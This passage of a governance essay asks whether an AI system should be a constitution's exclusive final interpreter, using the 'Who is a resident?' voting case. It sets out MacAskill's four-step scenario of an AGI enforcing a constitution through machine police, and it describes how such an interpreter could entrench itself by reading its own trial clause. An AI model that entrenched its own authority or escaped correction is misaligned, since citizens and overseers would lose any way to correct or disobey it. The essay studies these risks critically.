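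OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on rank. The December 2025 version puts root-level rules, which nobody can override, first, followed by instructions from OpenAI's system messages, from developers who build products on the model, and from users. Adjustable defaults come last. The model should follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its letter, and consider asking when a request is unclear. If two root-level principles conflict, it should default to inaction. The model then doesn't have to decide which principle matters more, but it still has to decide whether they conflict and what counts as inaction.

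Neither document sets up an independent body to rule on disputed readings. The model interprets the text first, usually with nobody checking, and the company can later change the text or retrain the model. Claude also has to interpret Anthropic's instruction about coherence, so Alexander and Schauer's regress arises here too. In their account, a community's acceptance of a practice stops the regress, but for an AI model the main thing that stops it is training, which the company controls.

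*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the governing text of a national AI model, with Denmark as the example, mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. A contested provision would have a main wording and one or more minority wordings of equal standing, with a record of who supported each and why. The deliberating body would mark a provision as contested only if the disagreement survived informed discussion, came from an identifiable group and concerned values, not facts. An underdetermined provision would deliberately leave the matter open, for instance where the laws of different countries conflict.

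On a contested provision, Beltoft and colleagues would let a model describe the range of reasonable views, use the main wording as a default, or refer the question to a person. Only the default would give Dana Reyes an answer she could act on without waiting for someone else. She could still see from the marking, before handing out a leaflet, whether the drafters had settled the question or left it open.

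## Should an AI interpreter have exclusive final say?

Somebody has to answer the questions that drafters leave open, however carefully the drafters mark them. Suppose a new country adopts a charter that it hopes will last for centuries, appoints an AI to interpret it, and makes the AI's readings final for everyone. Alexander and Schauer never discussed such an arrangement, so any conclusion about it is an inference from their argument. But they don't mention a court or a human being in any of the argument's six steps, and an AI interpreter seems to fit those steps about as well as nine justices do.

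### What an AI interpreter could offer

At the end of their 2000 reply, Alexander and Schauer acknowledged other candidates for the job of single interpreter but preferred the Supreme Court because they thought none of the others could speak as consistently. They also cited the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who held that law exists only where people can know what it is and how to comply with it. They argued that if several bodies say what the law is, people will probably end up with several versions of it. By that reasoning, an AI system that answered more consistently than the Court would have a better claim to the job.

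It would be hard to show that current models qualify, because in experiments their answers have changed when someone reworded or disputed a question. Holding a single official hearing for each question would reduce much of this problem.

Alexander and Schauer defend obedience to an interpreter that is sometimes wrong, so the fact that an AI interpreter will make mistakes does not refute the case for giving it the final say. An opponent has to show that its mistakes would be more frequent, more harmful or harder to correct than those of the alternatives.

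An AI interpreter could also answer far more questions than a court, because it could respond to everyone who asked, usually before anyone got into trouble. Dana Reyes could get an answer about her leaflets before printing them, without needing a lawyer. That would partly answer Neuborne's complaint that only people with money can get a second opinion from a judge.

An AI interpreter might also correct itself more easily, because it could reconsider a reading in the abstract. Nobody would have to break a settlement to get a new hearing, as Mississippi did with *Roe*. But the charter would need to limit such hearings strictly, because people couldn't rely on the answers if anyone could reopen any question at any time.

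Finally, an AI interpreter could compare each new case with every earlier one and treat like cases alike. American universities, whose research grants now depend partly on which appeals court covers them, would all get the same answer. This is fairer as long as the answer is tolerable. A terrible answer would apply to everyone at once, including people whose local judges would have rejected it.

### Acceptance and control

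On Alexander and Schauer's theory, an interpreter has authority only while people accept it, and that authority may rest on "nothing more secure than moment to moment acceptance". A clause in the charter that names the AI system as final interpreter cannot create that acceptance, just as Alexander and Schauer did not become America's supreme interpreters by writing a mock constitution that gave them the role. The Supreme Court gained acceptance over two centuries, partly because presidents found it useful. An AI interpreter would start with whatever trust the founders had in it, which later generations might not share.

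People could come to accept an AI interpreter, as they have accepted courts, but their acceptance may count for less if someone can manufacture it. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, predicts that people will eventually be able to choose the preferences of the beings they create, certainly AI systems and probably their own children. A dictator could then fill a country with citizens who sincerely endorsed him and would never rebel.

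If acceptance is only a social fact, as Alexander and Schauer hold, a population designed to accept its interpreter counts as having accepted it. Beltoft and colleagues apply a stricter test to AI constitutions, taken from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, under which a norm is legitimate only if everyone it affects could agree to it in free and reasoned discussion. Habermas's test seems better for citizens whose opinions someone else has chosen, although Beltoft and colleagues do not discuss such citizens.

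Whoever trains or updates the interpreter may in practice have the last word. Suppose the interpreter rules that a new tax violates the charter. The ministry that maintains the interpreter then retrains it for an unrelated reason, and the next version finds the tax valid. The ministry has had the last word on the tax, perhaps without intending to, although nothing in the charter gives it that power.

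Beltoft and colleagues insist that revisions to an AI constitution be public, but they leave open who should have custody of it, who may put changes into effect, and which changes are fundamental enough to need a higher threshold. But retraining can change how the AI reads the charter without changing its text, so a ban on secret edits would not cover it. If the charter forbade all updates to the AI, the people who trained the original version would permanently have the last word.

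### A founding text with its own enforcer

That last possibility is close to one that Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explored in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do more or less any intellectual work that people can. They argued that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of goals, and to build institutions that competently pursue them, for at least millions of years. Forethought's essay restates the argument with a constitution as the example. A country or alliance that dominated the world could proceed in four steps:

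1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give the AGI the power to enforce it. The AGI might run the country itself, or every military and police system might obey the constitution, prevent anyone from building systems that don't, and consult the AGI when the meaning is unclear.
3. Store copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in several places.
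4. Reload the original from time to time, to check that versions which have gone on learning still have the same goal.

MacAskill compares the fourth step to conjuring up "the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton" and asking them what the US Constitution means. He is describing what may become possible, not recommending it.

A stored AI interpreter partly solves the regress that Alexander and Schauer described, because the founders preserve a reader along with the text. If a later generation began to read "two" as 3, the original system could still correct them.

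The stored interpreter would be less help with questions the founders never considered. Caputo recalls H.L.A. Hart's view that anyone who tries to regulate the future is handicapped by relative ignorance of the facts and relative uncertainty about aims. The stored interpreter has both handicaps. Before it could rule on a technology invented three centuries later, somebody would have to brief it, and whoever wrote the briefing could influence the ruling. On some questions, the founders would have had no view to preserve.

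Sceptics doubt that an AGI's goals would stay the same for so long. People's values are mixed up with their habits, hunches and ways of thinking, and experience changes them. If the same is true of AGI, a system that keeps learning may gradually come to read the charter differently. Comparing the system with the stored original would reveal the change, but somebody would still have to decide whether the change was a fault or a sensible response to new facts.

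Written constitutions may also have less influence than the scenario requires. American officials today answer to parties, voters, donors and colleagues as well as to a text from 1787. This objection seems good as long as people carry out the interpreter's rulings, but much weaker if machines built to obey the interpreter carry them out.

Limiting an AI interpreter to a trial period might not remove the danger. MacAskill gives the example of a world government whose leaders are secure for ten years and use that time to make themselves secure for another twenty, and then for forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". An interpreter with exclusive final say could entrench itself in the same way without bad intentions, because it would also interpret the clause meant to end its trial.

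### Why its mistakes might last

Running many copies of an AI interpreter and letting them vote would catch few mistakes, because the copies would mostly make the same ones. Nine judges who are each right 70 per cent of the time, and who err independently, reach the right answer by majority vote about 90 per cent of the time. Nine copies of a model that is right 70 per cent of the time would stay close to 70 per cent. A real court gets only part of the benefit of voting, since justices who went to the same law schools and belong to the same party don't err independently either. Using models from different developers would help only as far as the models had different faults.

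Human courts also change as their members leave. Dahl found that new appointments keep the Supreme Court from disagreeing for long with the country's governing coalition, and MacAskill calls death a "natural brake" on entrenched values. Every justice who took part in *Plessy* had been dead for almost thirty years when the Court decided *Brown*. An AI interpreter does not die, and presidents could not replace it one member at a time.

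Alexander and Schauer might count an AI interpreter's insulation from politics in its favour, since they thought the Court's relative insulation from "political winds" was a clear virtue. But the justices they had in mind were mortal, and politicians chose their replacements. The charter could make up for this by having an elected body choose a new model every twenty years, but this would bring back some of the political influence that the AI was supposed to keep out. Caputo describes the underlying difficulty. A society has to give its decision-makers real power if they are to serve the public, but they may use that power against the public's wishes.

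The Supreme Court also depends on other people to carry out its rulings, as Hamilton pointed out. In MacAskill's scenario, the police and the army may consist of machines that follow the interpreter's reading. Nobody in such a country could do what Lincoln's government did after *Dred Scott*, when it left the judgment in place but treated free Black Americans as citizens.

Alexander and Schauer could defend a claim to absolute obedience because people could still refuse an order, and were sometimes right to. An AI interpreter whose rulings could not be disobeyed would remove that ability. A railway's absolute rule against passing red signals does little harm partly because a driver whose train is on fire will break it. If the train physically cannot pass a red signal, the passengers suffer all the harm from the rule's mistakes. Alexander and Schauer did not consider this case, but it seems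 to undermine their answer to Sherwin, because the asymmetry of authority does not help a subject who cannot disobey.

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) raise a related worry about government in general in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*. They start from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that free societies occupy a narrow corridor between a state that is too strong and one that is too weak. AGI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction, by strengthening the state's surveillance and control or by empowering private groups until the state lost its legitimacy. One channel they examine is the automation of decisions that officials now make at their own discretion.

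*The Enlightened Absolutists* draws a similar lesson from the ancient historian Polybius. In his account, Rome's constitution was stable because the consuls, the senate and the popular assemblies could each block the others, so its stability did not depend on Romans being virtuous. The essay concludes that constraints on power must be self-enforcing, meaning that several bodies must have the power to defend them and their own reasons to do so, whereas in MacAskill's scenario one system does all the defending.

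The power to refuse also has drawbacks. Automated enforcement would have let nine students into Central High School in September 1957 without paratroopers, and it could have desegregated other southern districts without waiting for lawsuits. Preserving the power that Lincoln used means leaving it to officials like Faubus as well.

### What accuracy is worth if errors last

The earlier calculation, with its invented numbers, can show how much the duration of a mistake matters. If two branches read the constitution separately and each is right with probability 0.7, the expected harm is 0.30 + 0.42*c* + 0.09*s*, where *c* is the harm of a disagreement and *s* is the extra harm when everyone is wrong at once. If an AI interpreter binds both branches and is right with probability 0.9, the expected harm is 0.10 + 0.10*s*. Everyone is wrong at once in 10 per cent of cases with the AI and 9 per cent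 without it, so *s* hardly affects the comparison and can be set to zero.

Suppose a disagreement does half as much harm as a shared mistake, so *c* is 0.5. The expected harm is then 0.30 + 0.21 = 0.51 with separate readings and 0.10 with the AI interpreter. The AI interpreter is much better, even though each branch is right most of the time.

But this assumes a mistake lasts equally long whoever makes it. If the AI's mistakes last *L* times as long as a branch's and do proportionally more harm, that harm is 0.10*L*. The AI's advantage disappears once *L* reaches about five.

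| Probability that the AI is right | Cost if its mistakes last as long as a branch's | How many times longer they can last before the advantage is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 2.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 5.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 51 |

If a branch takes twenty years on average to correct a mistake, an AI interpreter that is right 90 per cent of the time loses its advantage once its own mistakes last about a century. *Plessy* lasted 58 years, so a century is not absurdly long for a constitutional error. If the AI's mistakes lasted a million years, as they might under the arrangement that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman described, it would keep its advantage only if it were wrong in fewer than about one in 98,000 rulings.

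A defender of the AI interpreter can fairly reply that this calculation assumes branches' corrections last. If branches return to error as often as they correct it, they will still be wrong 30 per cent of the time in a thousand years, and an AI that is permanently wrong 10 per cent of the time will still be better. The argument from duration therefore depends on branches correcting errors more often than they return to them. Slavery and legally segregated schools have not come back in the United States, but Americans disagree about whether *Dobbs* corrected an error or made one.

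The parties would also dispute the figure of 0.9. To measure it, researchers would need a list of correct readings, and people who disagree about the charter would not agree on the list. An average can hide poor performance on hard questions, the only ones for which people need a final interpreter. An AI interpreter that gets 97 per cent of 900 easy questions right, and only 27 per cent of 100 hard ones, is right 90 per cent of the time overall.

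### Who is a resident?

There are options between giving an AI interpreter exclusive final say and having no AI interpreter at all. Suppose the charter of a new port city gives every "resident" a vote. Forty years later, 60,000 of its 300,000 adults are foreign workers who live in company housing on one-year permits, which the city nearly always renews. Agnes Bello, a crane operator who has lived there for eleven years, tries to register to vote. The AI interpreter rules that people whose permission to stay depends on a job are not residents.

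Both readings of the word are reasonable. Such permits did not exist when the founders wrote the charter, and nobody had asked them whether people in Bello's position should vote. Many of the workers think the ruling is a grave error. The case is hard for every design, because a city needs one electoral roll on polling day and the people harmed by a mistake cannot vote to correct it.

The charter could give the ruling one of three effects.

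| | Exclusive and final | Open to a limited override | Binding only in Bello's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can act next | The interpreter, and whoever can amend the charter or retrain the system | The city's assembly, which can declare permit workers residents for five years at a time | The election commission and the assembly, each on its own reading |
| What stays settled | Who may vote, in every election | Who may vote in the next election | That Bello may not vote |
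| How a grave error ends | The interpreter reverses itself, voters amend the charter, or someone retrains the system | The assembly overrides the ruling and keeps renewing the override | Other officials decline to apply the ruling to anyone else |

The best defence of giving an AI interpreter exclusive and final say is that it prevents rival electoral rolls, which are about the worst disagreement a city can have. If officials could read "resident" for themselves, some districts would let permit workers vote and others would not, and the losing party could claim that the new assembly was illegitimate. If only the AI's reading counts, everyone knows who can vote, and the losers can work on changing the rule. Alexander and Schauer make this argument for a supreme court, and applying it to an AI interpreter is an inference. MacAskill offers some support. He thinks two countries might both gain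 from a treaty enforced by AGI if it spared them a war or an economic conflict, though he adds that such a treaty need not last indefinitely.

However, the 240,000 people who already have the vote would decide on any amendment, and some of them gain from keeping the workers out. The interpreter would also decide what the amendment meant. Taney's ruling likewise shut Black Americans out of the courts that might have overturned it. The workers could still strike, protest or leave. On Alexander and Schauer's theory, the interpreter would lose its authority if enough people stopped accepting it. But it would keep its power if it also controlled the electoral roll and the police.

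**Open to a limited override.** This is roughly the Canadian arrangement, with an AI interpreter in place of the court. Canada does not let legislatures override the right to vote, and the port city would need a similar safeguard, such as letting the assembly widen the electorate but never narrow it. The best defence of the design is that only one answer applies at a time, so nobody disputes the electoral roll on polling day, yet elected people can end a bad ruling by a public vote without waiting for the interpreter or its developer. Tushnet, Gardbaum and Waldron discussed legislatures that answer human judges, so extending their arguments to an AI interpreter is again an inference.

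On the earlier numbers, the override could reduce the loss from mistakes considerably. If the interpreter has exclusive final say and its mistakes last ten times as long as a branch's, the loss is 1.00, compared with 0.51 for separate readings. If the assembly ends three quarters of those mistakes as quickly as a branch would have, but also wrongly overrides 5 per cent of the correct rulings for an ordinary length of time, the loss falls to 0.37.

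But an assembly chosen by the 240,000 may not want to end this mistake. A panel that included permit workers would be more likely to, and the charter could give it the power to override. Beltoft and colleagues suggest that the make-up of such a body matters a great deal. In their computer simulation of a process for revising an AI constitution, the text stayed stable even when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as people of good faith held three quarters of the seats on the deliberating committee. But a simulation can't show how real people would behave, and someone would have to choose the committee.

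They also want a constitution to record minority wordings, which would help too. In the port city, a minority wording that counted anyone with five years' residence would give the assembly a text to adopt. The recorded wordings would also let auditors see whether the same group kept losing.

A limited override expires, so if the assembly forgets to renew it or loses interest, the interpreter's reading returns and the workers lose their votes. The charter could instead put the time limit on the ruling, so that any reading that took away someone's vote would lapse after five years unless the assembly confirmed it. This adapts Alexander's suggestion that courts follow some mistaken rulings only for a fixed time. Someone other than the interpreter should decide whether an override is valid, because the interpreter could read the override clause so narrowly that it never applied.

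**The interpreter's ruling could bind only in Bello's case.** The interpreter would decide cases, and other officials would keep their own reading of the constitution. The best defence of this design is the one Lincoln and Bates gave for their treatment of *Dred Scott*. The city would respect the judgment, so Bello could not vote, but the election commission could go on registering the other workers. A grave error would harm only one person, and nobody would have to win an amendment or a vote in the assembly to contain it. The commission could also refuse to extend a ruling that took votes away from some other group. *The Enlightened Absolutists* supports the general idea that separate powers should be able to check one another, though this design is an inference from the departmentalist argument.

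The one worker who asked the interpreter for help would then, oddly, be the only one who couldn't vote. If the commission registered the workers and the assembly disagreed, the assembly might also refuse to seat the winners of the election. One branch similarly did not consider itself bound by another when the citizenship of Duane and William Smith was questioned. In a close election, such a refusal could leave the city with two groups claiming to be its government.

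Departmentalism leaves other officials room to act because a court can decide only a limited number of cases. An AI interpreter could decide 60,000 in an afternoon. If a losing candidate challenged every permit worker on the roll, the ruling in Bello's case would in practice cover them all by evening. The charter could prevent this by letting people bring cases only about rights they claim for themselves. Workers whom the commission had registered would then be safe from challenge, and any worker it had turned away could get a ruling within minutes, without a lawyer.

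Other officials also need to be able to interpret the constitution themselves. The election commission might replace its clerks with software, and the cheapest software might be another copy of the AI interpreter. The interpreter's reading of "resident" would then apply to the whole voter roll, although nobody had voted to make it final.
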